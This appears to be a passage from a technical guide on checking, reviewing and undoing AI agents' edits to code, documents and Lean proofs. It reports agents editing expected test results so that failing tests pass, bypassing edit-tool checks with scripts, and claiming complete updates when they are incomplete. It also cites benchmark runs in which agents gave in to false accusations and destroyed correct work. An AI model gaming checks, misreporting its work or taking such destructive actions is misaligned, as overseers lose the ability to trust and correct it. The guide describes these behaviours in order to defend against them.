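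The editor then checks the result against 110 rules before saving it. Twenty-three of the rules produce warnings, and the other 87 cover errors. For 65 of the error rules, the editor always rejects the change. For most of the other 22, it repairs the problem itself, but it rejects some errors if the model wrote them directly rather than causing them as side effects. A rejected change leaves the project untouched, and the agent receives a message that names the clip and the field and often includes possible repairs. In one trial, a trim would have attached the music to a point one frame before the start of a question. The agent received a suggestion to attach the music to a different clip, and it corrected only that part of its change.

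Zeng and Zhong removed each component in turn and repeated the requests with the same model, GPT-6 Luna. They also ran control requests, which asked for the same kind of edit in a project where nothing depended on the missing component. In the rule-checking condition, they also removed the related prompt instructions and some automatic repairs.

| Component removed | Dependent edits passed, full editor | Without the component | Control edits passed, full editor | Without the component |
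|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derived consequences | 230 of 232 | 199 of 232 | 136 of 136 | 135 of 136 |
| Rule checking and repair | 46 of 48 | 10 of 48 | 47 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

Without derived consequences, all 33 failures in video editing left captions or other attached clips beside the wrong words, much as a handbook might still contain an old payment term after the term has changed.

Without the rules, the agent used characters that the title font couldn't draw, or froze the picture during a dissolve because there wasn't enough footage. It could still work within the footage limit when the request mentioned the shortage, and 10 of 12 dissolves passed. When the request didn't mention it, the agent didn't check for it, and all 12 failed.

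The controls are good evidence that the missing components caused the failures, since the same model performed almost perfectly on requests that didn't depend on them. It is less clear how much the components would help in ordinary editing. The researchers wrote the requests to exercise these features, and the dependent edits in the first test had 5 or 15 clips attached after the cuts. The 232 trials came from only 32 requests, and the 48 trials from only 16, all on variations of two short films. In an earlier experiment with a broader set of requests, removing either component alone made no statistically significant difference to the main measure. Every trial was a single turn, and another model might need the components more or less than GPT-6 Luna did.

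An edit can pass the rules and still be wrong. Across the conditions of the main experiment, 61 failed trials saved an edit, and 57 of the resulting projects passed the full rulebook.

Unlike PatchBoard, Cassette-Editor leaves out any part of a change it can't interpret, saves the rest and reports the omission. A request to split a clip can then end up as a trim, because the second half is missing. This happened in only 7 of 1,927 trials, all of which eventually passed. For a payment term, saving the whole change or none of it is safer, because a partly applied change is the inconsistency the team wants to prevent.

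### What carries over to prose

A caption's new position can be calculated, but few sentences in a handbook depend on each other so exactly. The exact dependencies mostly involve cross-references, clause numbers, defined terms, repeated quantities, and the dates and totals in worked examples. Once someone has recorded what each of these depends on, editing software for contracts or manuals could derive or check them all without a language model.

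For the rest of the text, someone has to search by meaning and read the passages the search finds. The sentence "Each invoice falls due around the time the next one arrives" isn't generated by a formula, so someone has to decide what the page should now tell customers. They might explain that two invoices can be open at once, or remove the sentence.

A team doesn't have to formalise everything in advance. When a customer points out that the handbook still allows "a month", the developer can replace the phrase with a reference to the stored payment term instead of just correcting it. The next time the term changes, the team will have one fewer place to update by hand.

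## Catching silent errors and undoing them

After changing the payment term everywhere it could find it, the agent reports that the job is done. It would report much the same if it had broken something, so the team needs checks that don't rely on its report. It makes sense to run the quickest checks first, such as whether a spreadsheet opens, before someone spends twenty minutes reviewing it.

The costs in the table are rough estimates for a change that touches five files. The estimate for the model review is based on 50,000 input tokens at Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million.

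| Check | Catches | Lets through | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing or compiling | A missing bracket, a corrupted workbook | `invoice.total` where the code needs `invoice.subtotal` | Seconds |
| Types and schemas | A due date stored as text, an invoice without a customer number | A wrong value of the right kind | Seconds, once someone has written the rules |
| Tests of earlier behaviour | An invoice total that changes when only an email should have | Behaviour that no test covers, and errors older than the tests | Minutes, plus upkeep |
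| Preservation checks | A lost exemption for disputed invoices, a formula replaced by a number | Mistakes inside the part that the agent was free to change | Seconds, plus the time to state what may change |
| Diff by meaning | "Must" turned into "may" in a clause that the agent also reformatted | A passage that should have changed and didn't | A minute or two of reading, plus a parser for each format |
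| Review by a second model | A worked example that contradicts the new term | Errors that both models make, and facts that neither can see | About $0.40 |
| Review by a person | A plausible rule that the company never agreed to | Whatever a tired reader skips | 20 minutes or more |

A type defines what kind of value a variable can hold, and a schema does the same for a data file, often with limits such as a maximum payment term of 90 days. Both catch only errors that break a rule someone thought to write. Most of the wrong edits that Cassette-Editor saved had passed all of its rules.

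A test of earlier behaviour compares a program's output before and after a change. For example, a developer can have the billing service calculate last month's invoices before the change, save the results, then repeat the calculation afterwards and list the differences. If the change was only meant to reword an email, the list should be empty. The test doesn't catch existing mistakes, so a late fee that was wrong before the change and is still wrong after it will go unnoticed. An agent can also make a failing test pass by editing the expected result. The harness can block such edits, or show them to the developer separately from the rest of the change.

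A diff by meaning compares what a parser extracts from each version, rather than the characters. The team can reuse the parser it wrote to test models on the billing specification. The diff then ignores new line breaks and reports "clause 8.3: late fee 2% → 1%". But no diff can show an edit that the agent failed to make. If the handbook still gives customers "a month", that sentence is the same in both versions, and only a search or a reader will find it.

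### Checking what should have stayed the same

DocOps, the benchmark for editing office files, is a good model for preservation checks. For each task, Jiang and colleagues provide a program that opens the finished file and inspects its internal structure, which a picture of the page wouldn't show. The program doesn't compare the file with a single correct answer, because most tasks have several acceptable results. It tests three kinds of condition. For a request to add October to the billing team's late-fee workbook, they might be:

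- Structural conditions: the yearly total is a working formula that includes October, and not a typed number.
- Required text: the new column has a heading that contains "October". The DocOps programs look for keywords so that different correct wordings can pass.
- Preservation conditions: the other worksheets, the hidden table of fee rates and the protected styles are as they were before.

To check how reliable these programs were, the researchers had a doctoral student in computer science independently judge 128 of the programs' decisions. The student agreed with 122. Of the other six, three were bad files that had passed and three were good files that had failed. For silent errors, the share of passes that are wrong matters most. If half of the 128 decisions were passes, about one pass in twenty would be wrong.

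The researchers also took 36 correct files and damaged them in 180 ways, including wrong content, broken structure and changes outside the task's scope. The programs caught 174 of these. A team can test its own checks the same way in a few minutes by replacing a formula with its current value, or deleting a worksheet, and seeing whether the checks report an error.

Writing a separate program for every request would take longer than most edits. It is quicker to state which files or clauses the agent may change and require everything else to stay identical. For a typo in the refund clause, the harness can enforce this rule without interpreting the text. The rule is harder to apply to a change of payment term, because nobody knows the full list of affected places in advance. In that case the team can review any changed file that it didn't expect.

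### Review by a second model

A model's judgment of whether two versions of a document match is weak evidence, since GPT 5.4's ratings tracked the parser-based scores poorly in DELEGATE-52. A model reviewer does better when it checks individual claims against the source files.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VERIHARNESS*, built a reviewer on this principle. It uses the same model as the agent that did the work, and it needs ten independent attempts at each task. Suppose the task is to report a company's revenue for 2025. Some attempts take 100 million from a draft report and others take 120 million from the final one, but they all give the amount in dollars. The review then has three steps, each in its own context:

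1. A disagreement resolver looks at the points on which the attempts differ. It checks the version history, finds that the final report replaced the draft, and settles on 120 million.
2. A consensus challenger looks at the points on which they all agree, and at requirements that they may all have missed. It checks the source's metadata and finds that the currency should be euros.
3. An adjudicator reads both sets of findings, chooses the best attempt and lists the corrections to make to it.

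The second step exists because agreement between attempts proved to be poor evidence of correctness. On one benchmark of professional tasks, when all ten of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. Where the attempts disagreed, at least one had the correct answer on 74% of the disputed points, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time.

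The table shows average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, across five benchmarks of documents, spreadsheets and code.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no review | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote among ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Reviewer with the same files and tools but no set procedure, choosing and correcting an attempt | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| VeriHarness, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
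| VeriHarness, choosing and correcting an attempt | 53.4 | 56.1 |

According to the researchers' unrounded figures, the full method gained 6.2 points with Gemini and 6.4 with Claude. With Claude, the resolver alone scored 54.3 and the challenger alone scored 52.6, so the two mostly found different errors.

These are real gains, but even with a careful reviewer, the average score was still far below perfect. If VeriHarness had always chosen the best of Claude's ten attempts, it would have scored 63.1 without correcting anything. The challenger never overturned a claim that all ten attempts had right, which makes it fairly safe to use. But in about 70% of the shared errors it let stand, it had checked an earlier result, found it correct and stopped before the step that contained the mistake.

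Ten attempts are also expensive. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or nearly $40 for every ten, before any review. That may be reasonable for the annual accounts but not for a reminder email. For routine edits, the billing team could use the cheaper parts of the design: a fresh context, access to the files, and an instruction to look for ways the result could be wrong.

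### When the reviewer sees the same misleading output

A reviewer can reason well and still approve an error if its evidence leaves something out. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) found this problem in an AI research assistant that searches the historical archive of the Pilsudski Institute in New York. A search for documents from 1920 printed "Found 20 document(s)". The archive had 4,772, but the tool returned at most 20 and didn't mention the limit. The assistant could then tell a user there were 20 documents, and a reviewer that compared this answer with the tool's output would find that they matched.

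Jeffries wrote 30 false answers of this sort and showed each to three model reviewers, first with the tool's misleading output and then with a version that stated its limits. The reviewers accepted the false answers in all 90 reviews with the misleading output and rejected them in all 90 with the corrected output. The answers were the same in both conditions, so the output must have caused the difference.

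These 30 answers covered three kinds of defect: a search that stopped partway through a long text, a list that was cut short, and an estimated page number that looked exact. Correcting the output helped much less with a fourth kind, in which agents confused the ID numbers of documents with those of scanned pages. The three reviewers each judged ten false answers of this kind, and their verdicts were to accept in 18 of 30 cases before the correction and 14 of 30 after it. Labeling the numbers wasn't enough, and a tool that rejected the wrong kind of number would probably be safer.

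Another experiment used 46 wrong answers that agents had actually written, and varied both the question reviewers were asked and the evidence they saw. The table shows how often reviewers accepted the answers.

| Question to the reviewer | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Better evidence only partly helped reviewers who had to judge whether the tool's output supported the answer. All the tests used defects from one archive's software, so rates may differ in other systems, but the same kind of error could easily occur in a codebase. If a search of the billing service prints "Found 50 matches" when there are 83, the agent will update 50 places and report that it has updated them all. A second model will miss the other 33 whether it reads the same output or runs the same search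 again. The tool should print "showing 50 of 83", and the instructions should tell the reviewer to check whether the change is correct and complete.

### What to leave for a person

A person reading at 250 words a minute needs more than an hour and a half to read the whole 50-page handbook, and would still miss most contradictions if the novelists in the *Lost in Stories* study are typical. Reviewers' time is better spent on a short list of changes in meaning and the points the model reviewer couldn't settle.

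People also have to answer questions that can't be settled from the files. If the specification applies the late fee to the amount before tax, a model can check whether the code matches, but only someone at the company can confirm that this is still the policy. A product manager who reads "late fee now starts on day 46 instead of day 31" can object at once, even if she can't read the code.

### Artifacts in which a computer checks every step

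Formal mathematics has the strictest automatic checking of any large artifact. Mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs as code in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before it. Every proof names the results it uses. If an agent changes a theorem and a later proof no longer follows from it, that proof fails to compile, so Lean catches a missed dependency that would be a silent error in a handbook.

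Agents have used this kind of checking to build artifacts hundreds of times the size of the billing service. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles. Axiom staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work exposed 34 notable problems in the published record, besides many misprints. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that one was a fault in a published argument, which the new proof avoids by a different route.

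Anthropic has done the same for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes two proofs. For the first, in August, dozens of agents and one researcher took 11 days to write 13 million lines. Early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which smaller statements each statement depends on and which are ready to prove. It keeps every statement and its proof in a separate file that compiles on its own. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform, counts 29,500 intermediate theorems.

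In the second run, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. They started with 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first run, and shared their notes through a database. A grader checked each proof they submitted to the shared version. The final proof was a seventh as long as the first.

Checking takes a lot of computing. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, reports that the first proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Lean's entire mathematics library, even on a machine with 96 processor cores. Splitting the work into separate files helps, because the computer doesn't have to recheck all 13 million lines after an edit to one proof.

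### What a proof checker can't tell

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but it can't check that the statement means what people think it means. If a file defines "prime" as "any whole number above zero", Lean will accept a proof that 1 is prime. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny files that all compile, six of them deceptive. Three used misleading definitions or types and passed every automatic check, including a second, independently written kernel, so the only way to catch them was to read the definitions.

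How much people have to read depends on how the work will be used. For a single theorem, they only need to understand the final statement and the definitions it relies on, because the kernel has checked the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem involves only whole numbers and powers, and Anthropic used a comparison program to confirm that the statement matched the one already in Lean's library. The classification of finite simple groups requires more reading because its statement refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 individual ones.

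Every definition in a library matters because other people may build on any of them. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents such a library, with 16 million lines based on a standard reference on algebraic geometry. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support such large projects but warn that a badly done one would probably cause lasting damage. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, states that people still have to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

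A Chinese project, FormaTheoria, combines the kernel with other checks. According to *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), it runs independent tasks in parallel but makes changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. It also has a separate review stage and stops to ask a person about doubtful cases. The project had reached 994,000 lines by August 2026. It resolved a conflict between definitions from two classic sources, each of which could have compiled on its own.

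The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean give different answers when it ran the same code in two different ways. This produced a contradiction, and because anything can be proved from a contradiction, it allowed a very short false proof of Fermat's theorem. Lean's developers merged the main fix about three hours after the report and the rest within five days.

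Proof checking is still far stricter than any check available for a handbook. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that three have since been retracted over a sign error, and that none of these had Lean code. It also advises testing AI-written Lean before relying on it, because code that compiles can still contain tricks like the ones in Sonny's files.

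The billing team could prove in the same way that its code charges exactly the late fee defined in a formal specification. But if the specification said `total` where the company meant `subtotal`, the proof would still succeed and customers would pay too much.

### Undoing one change and keeping the rest

Some errors will get past every check, so the team also needs a way to remove them later. Most programmers use Git, a program that stores a project's history as a series of commits. A commit is a saved version of the files with a short message about what changed.

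Each commit should contain one change. If the agent corrects the late fee, renames some functions and rewrites the refund page in a single commit, nobody can undo the refund page rewrite without losing the other two changes. The developer can have the agent commit after each request, once its changes pass the quick checks, and quote the request in the commit message. A later reader can then compare what someone asked for with what the agent did.

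Many harnesses also save checkpoints, which are automatic snapshots taken before a turn or an edit. Restoring one returns the files to that state and discards all later work, so it suits mistakes that the developer notices at once.

Git can undo an older mistake by reverting the commit that introduced it. This creates a new commit that makes the opposite change and leaves later work in place. Suppose commit 12 introduced a wrong late fee and there are now 64 commits. The revert applies cleanly if nobody has changed those lines since. Otherwise, Git reports a conflict and a person or agent has to decide what the lines should contain. Git treats each Word file or spreadsheet as a single block, so it can't separate an old edit from later ones in the same file. That is a good reason to keep the specification and handbook as plain text and generate the Word version from it.

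A revert that applies without conflicts can still leave the project inconsistent. The refund code in commit 15 may depend on the function from commit 12 without sharing a line with it, so reverting commit 12 could break the refund code. After a revert, as after any other edit, the team has to rerun the checks and search for dependent passages.

### Finding the commit that caused the error

The developer may know that the late fee is wrong today and was right 64 commits ago, without knowing when it changed. Testing the versions one by one could take dozens of tests. Bisection takes six, because each test halves the number of suspects (2⁶ = 64):

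| Test | Version tested | Late fee | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Wrong | 1 to 32 |
| 2 | 16 | Wrong | 1 to 16 |
| 3 | 8 | Right | 9 to 16 |
| 4 | 12 | Wrong | 9 to 12 |
| 5 | 10 | Right | 11 and 12 |
| 6 | 11 | Right | 12 |

A binary search through a thousand commits would take only ten tests. Git can run the search automatically if the developer supplies a script that checks whether a version is right. For prose, the script could recalculate the worked example in the handbook and compare the result with the printed amount.

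The method depends on a reliable test, because one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half of the history. If the developer asks a model to judge each version and the model is right 90% of the time, the chance of six correct answers in a row is about 53% (0.9⁶), assuming the mistakes are independent. The commits also have to be small. If the search ends at a commit with forty unrelated edits, the developer still has to work out which one caused the error.

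### Why a late discovery costs more

Bisection keeps the search short even after months, but the repair takes more work the longer an error goes unnoticed, because later work copies it. For example, if each wrong passage has a 10% chance per turn of leading the agent to write another, one wrong passage becomes an expected 1.1ᵏ after k turns, or 1.6 after five turns, 6.7 after 20 and 45 after 40. Most real errors spread more slowly or not at all, but nobody knows in advance which ones will spread.

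The growth affects when each check is worth running. Parsing, schema checks and preservation checks cost so little that the harness can run them after every edit. Tests and a semantic diff make sense before each commit. A model's review costs 40 cents and is worth running before other work builds on a change, such as when the agent has finished a new fee calculation and the next request is for refunds.

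A person should review a change before it has effects outside the files. Git can restore last week's late-fee code, but it can't unsend invoices already sent with the wrong fee.

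## Editing the same files as people do

While the agent works on the billing service, the developer and the product manager keep editing the same files by hand, so the agent can accidentally overwrite their changes. At 10:00 the agent reads the late-fee settings to add the three-day grace period the product manager wants to give customers. At 10:05 the developer raises the late fee from 1% to 2% and saves the file. At 10:10 the agent writes the whole file back from the copy in its context, which resets the fee to 1%.

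```python
# 10:00, the agent reads
LATE_FEE_RATE = 0.01
GRACE_DAYS = 0

# 10:05, the developer saves
LATE_FEE_RATE = 0.02
GRACE_DAYS = 0

# 10:10, the agent writes
LATE_FEE_RATE = 0.01
GRACE_DAYS = 3
```

The grace period is right, but the late fee is back at 1%, and there is no error message. Database engineers call this a lost update. If the developer hadn't committed the new rate yet, Git has no record of it. A comparison with the last commit shows only the line about the grace period, so even a careful reviewer would approve the change.

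A search-and-replace edit of the second line would have kept the new rate. But agents sometimes rewrite whole files, so the harness needs to stop them from overwriting changes they haven't seen.

### Refusing edits based on an old copy

*Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes a framework for building agents. The framework's edit tool keeps a list of the files the agent has read in the current conversation. If the agent tries to edit any other file, the tool returns the error "You must read the file before editing it".

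For the second check, the framework stores a hash of each file the agent reads, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. In practice, any change to the contents produces a different hash. At 10:10 the hash of the late-fee settings no longer matches the one from 10:00, so the tool rejects the edit, reports when the agent last read the file and when the file changed, and tells the agent to read it again. The agent then sees the 2% rate and adds the grace period below it. The tool makes the comparison, so the check doesn't depend on the model remembering a rule.

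The check only covers the file the agent is about to edit. If the agent puts the old rate into a reminder email, the edit goes through because the email template hasn't changed. To catch this, at the end of each turn the harness could list every file the agent read that has since changed on disk. An agent can also bypass an edit tool by changing files with a script. Roman and Roman don't report how often their checks stop an edit or how many errors they prevent.

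### Five arrangements for two writers

A version check is one of several ways to let a person and an agent work on the same files.

| Arrangement | How it works | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock or lease | One writer has the sole right to save for a while | Changes by anyone else during that time | The other writer has to wait |
| Version check | Anyone can save, but only if they have read the current version | Overwriting a change that the writer hasn't seen | In a busy file, the agent keeps having to reread |
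| Separate branches | Each writer works on a copy, and Git combines the copies later | Interference while the work is going on | Conflicts appear only at the end |
| Live merging | Software combines everyone's edits as they type | Waiting and lost edits | The agent reads a clause that someone is halfway through changing |
| Suggestions | The agent proposes a change and a person accepts it | Changes that nobody approved | The text changes before anyone accepts the suggestion |

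A lease is a lock that expires at a set point, such as the end of the agent's turn, so a crashed agent can't block the file forever.

Live merging usually relies on a conflict-free replicated data type, or CRDT. Each person's computer holds a copy of the document and applies edits immediately, and the CRDT guarantees that all copies end up the same, whatever order the edits arrive in. But the merged text can still be inconsistent. If the product manager changes "30 days" to "14 days" in one sentence while the agent adds "the 30 days begin on the invoice date" after it, every copy will contain the same contradiction.

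Version checks on the billing service add so little overhead that they can stay on all the time. A branch suits a request that will take the agent an hour. Suggestions make more sense for the handbook, where the product manager cares about the wording.

### Merges that succeed and still contradict

Separate branches can produce the same kind of contradiction. Suppose the product manager changes the payment term in the specification from 30 days to 14 on one branch. On another, the agent adds a clause that sends customers a reminder on day 25, five days before payment is due. The two edits touch different lines, so Git merges them without reporting a conflict, and the reminder now goes out 11 days after the due date.

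*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three layers of conflict. In a textual conflict, two branches change the same lines, or one branch deletes a file that the other edits, and Git stops the merge until someone decides what to keep. In a build conflict, the text merges but the program doesn't compile, for example because one branch adds a required input to a function and the other adds a call without it. In a semantic conflict, everything merges and runs but the parts contradict each other, as with the reminder clause. The billing service is written in Python, which has no compiler to catch the missing input, so a build conflict there can stay hidden until the program reaches the faulty call.

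Textual conflicts are the easiest to count. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, simulated merging 107,026 pull requests by coding agents and found conflicts in 27.7%. The rate ranged from 15.4% for GitHub Copilot to 32.3% for OpenAI Codex. These figures probably overstate how often agents' pull requests conflict, because the sample contains only unmerged ones, and a conflict is one reason for not merging. A more useful finding for teams is that smaller pull requests conflicted less often. Those that changed about two lines conflicted 9.9% of the time, compared with nearly 30% for those that changed about 25.

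Agents' changes also conflict with each other. In the 2,807 projects that Xu and colleagues examined, 79% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another pull request from an agent. They merged one such pair from each of 716 projects. Pairs from the same agent conflicted in 19.8% of cases, and pairs from different agents in 41.7%. Only 122 projects had overlapping work from different agents, and those projects may be unusual in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that mixing agents causes conflicts. About 42% of the conflicts were over whole files, with one pull request deleting a file that the other had edited, or both creating different files with the same name.

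Neither study covers conflicts between an agent and a person working side by side, and neither counts merges that succeeded but left a contradiction. A clean merge still needs the same checks as any other edit.

### Taking turns with one history

Cassette-Editor, the video editor that works out the consequences of an edit, combines version checks with a lease. Every time the agent reads the project, it also gets the document's version number. The lease gives the agent the sole right to save changes from when it starts work on a request until it finishes or pauses to ask something. During the lease, the editor refuses manual edits, including undo.

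The lease doesn't protect against edits the user made before the agent started. The conversation may still contain clip references from the previous request, and these may be out of date if the user has trimmed a clip since then. So in Zeng and Zhong's system, the editor rejects a patch unless the agent has read the current version during the same request. If the user edits the project while the agent is paused, the agent can't resume that request.

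Accepted edits go into one shared history, whoever made them. The user can undo the agent's last step or return to the state before the agent's run, and the agent can undo a step the user made. If someone undoes a step and then makes a different edit, the editor keeps the undone work on a branch. Only the user can switch back to that branch.

Undoing an old step while keeping later ones takes more work. Suppose the user moves a title by hand, makes several other edits and then asks for the title to go back. The agent reads the project as it was before the move and writes the old position into the current version as a new edit. The model has to allow for anything that later edits changed. It passed all 12 trials that involved reversing an earlier change.

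Shutting people out is tolerable when a request takes little more than a minute, as it did on average in those trials, but it would be a nuisance in a codebase where a turn can last an hour. Zeng and Zhong also say they haven't measured whether errors build up when a person and the agent take turns for a long time.

### Agents that can only comment

Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026), in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, tested the opposite arrangement, in which people edit freely and agents never edit the text themselves. Their shared editor merges edits live, and agents reply in the comments. A person can add an agent's suggestion to the text or replace the selected passage with it, edit the result and then approve it. Thirty people in 14 teams, mostly students and university staff, used the editor for a week, many of them on real projects. The agents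 ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

Teams could define their own agents, such as a reviewer or a grammar checker, and created 39. People were happy to use an agent that a teammate had set up, but they rarely changed its settings. Of the 11 changes to agents' profiles, the agent's creator made 10.

Participants accepted 136 suggestions that agents made in reply to people's comments, but only 16 from comments that agents started while working through the whole document. Agents started 376 of these comments, while people started 92 comments. When someone asks about a selected sentence, the reply appears where they are already working. A batch of comments across the document gives them more to read, and some people ignored some of these comments.

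Participants complained most about wordy output. Agents left too many comments and made them too long. Some suggestions opened with chatty phrases like "Sure, here's a draft", which went into the document. A newer model might write more concisely, but the number of comments also depends on how people start the agent. Most participants preferred to start tasks themselves, and only 7 of the 67 tasks they set up ran automatically. One said, "You're always afraid that some changes will happen to your documents."

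People accepted replies to their own comments after about two minutes on average, and replies to a teammate's comments after about an hour. The passage can change within an hour, so an editor that holds suggestions until someone accepts them needs the same version check as one that lets agents edit the text directly. Because the study had no comparison group and didn't check the finished texts for contradictions, it shows how teams like to work with agents, but not whether comments keep a document more consistent than direct edits do.

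### When a person wrongly says the work is broken

People can also introduce errors into a file without editing it themselves. If the product manager remembers an old rule and tells the agent that the late fee is wrong, the agent may change code that matches the specification.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* measures how often agents give in to this kind of false accusation. Each of its 365 tasks starts with correct work, which the agent has either just finished or inherited with explanatory notes. The agent is then told, in a message or a file, that the work caused a later problem. It can find good reasons to leave the work alone, such as an approved ticket, but the fact that would settle the matter is in an outside system it can't reach. The agent should keep the work and ask for evidence. Afterwards a program replays events that depend on the work, such as 60 secure connections to a website,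 and counts the work as damaged if any fail.

In that website task, a manager blames the site's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol noted that no replacement existed and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, then removed it.

Among 14 models in Claude Code, the share of runs with damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. The researchers also ran three of the models in other harnesses:

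| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | Codex | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.2% | 49.7% | 49.9% | 47.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 27.3% | 43.1% | 37.2% | 39.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 41.7% | 32.7% | 35.0% | 30.0% |

No harness was safest for all three models. Claude Code was the safest harness for Grok 4.5 and the least safe for MiniMax-M3, so a team has to test the combination of model and harness it uses.

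Accusations were especially effective when they appeared in the project's own files, where agents accepted them and made the destructive edit in 39.7% of runs. A wrong line in a standing instruction file can therefore do more harm than a wrong remark in conversation. Having just checked the work didn't help much either. Agents that had built the work themselves were about seven percentage points less likely to resist on the basis of evidence than agents that had inherited it with notes, although the average damage was about the same.

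The researchers tried three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 across the four harnesses. With no remedy, the two models damaged the work in 41.9% of runs.

- A written rule told the agent to present new evidence that it could check in the workspace before undoing verified work. The rate fell to 13.2%.
- A gate in the harness blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action a second time. The rate fell to 11.9%.
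- A similar gate closed only when the recent conversation looked like a false confession or showed the agent ignoring evidence. The rate fell to 10.8%.

The written rule is the obvious remedy to try first, since it takes a sentence or two and did nearly as well as the gates. But every accusation in the benchmark is false, so an agent that refused to change anything would get a perfect score. Nobody has shown how often these remedies would stop an agent from fixing a real fault. A second confirmation also does little to protect against an honest mistake, because a product manager who misremembers the rule will probably confirm the mistake. It is better to phrase a complaint as a question, such as "A customer says this late fee is too high. Does it match clause 8.3?", and decide on a change after seeing the answer.

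### What reviewers still read

Most of these arrangements rely on someone reading what the agent wrote, but the records of open-source projects suggest that people read less of it over time.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests in 2025 by 400 people who reviewed them repeatedly. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and reviewers wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general.

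Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but the data could also mean that the agents' code improved. The agents received updates during those months, and the study did not measure the quality of their code. The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it looks, because reviewers have less to comment on when they approve a change than when they ask for corrections.

The number of changes also matters. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects in AI research and found that someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The review rate was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors rather than individual pull requests. The rate fell below 30% for accounts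 that submit large numbers of automated changes.

Even a recorded review may not mean that a person read the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agents' pull requests with a visible review, 57.6% had been reviewed only by other agents and 8.1% only by people. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes an engineer at a financial technology startup who has agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer reads their findings and decides whether to post the review, and the platform records this as a person's approval.

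That can be a sensible division of labour if the person adds something. A second engineer at the startup said that reviewing helped when it meant testing the change against something outside the diff, such as extreme values, but added little when it meant just reading the diff. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites a similar pattern among Claude Code users. Compared with beginners, experienced users more often let the agent act without asking, but they also interrupted it more often.

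A person can only do this if the change is a manageable size. Small pull requests are easier to read and less likely to conflict, while over-editing wastes a reviewer's attention on lines nobody asked for. When a large diff is unavoidable, software can help sort it. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, a model-based reviewer that ranks regions of a diff by how serious their problems could be and gives low priority to style issues.

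### How well people know what the agent wrote

Someone who wrote the late-fee code knows roughly where to look when a fee is wrong. Two experiments tested how much of that knowledge people lose when a model writes the code.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, researchers and developers write one short program alone and another with a chatbot. Oertel and colleagues then asked the participants to find errors they had planted in both programs and in a third that the participants had never seen.

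| Program | Average time to write it | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 14 min 31 s | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | – | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The chatbot saved ten minutes of writing and added only 30 seconds of searching, but participants missed 20% of the errors instead of 11.5%. The harm from a missed error in a billing system can outweigh the ten minutes saved. People who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less well. They also didn't use the saved time for extra checking. One participant described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

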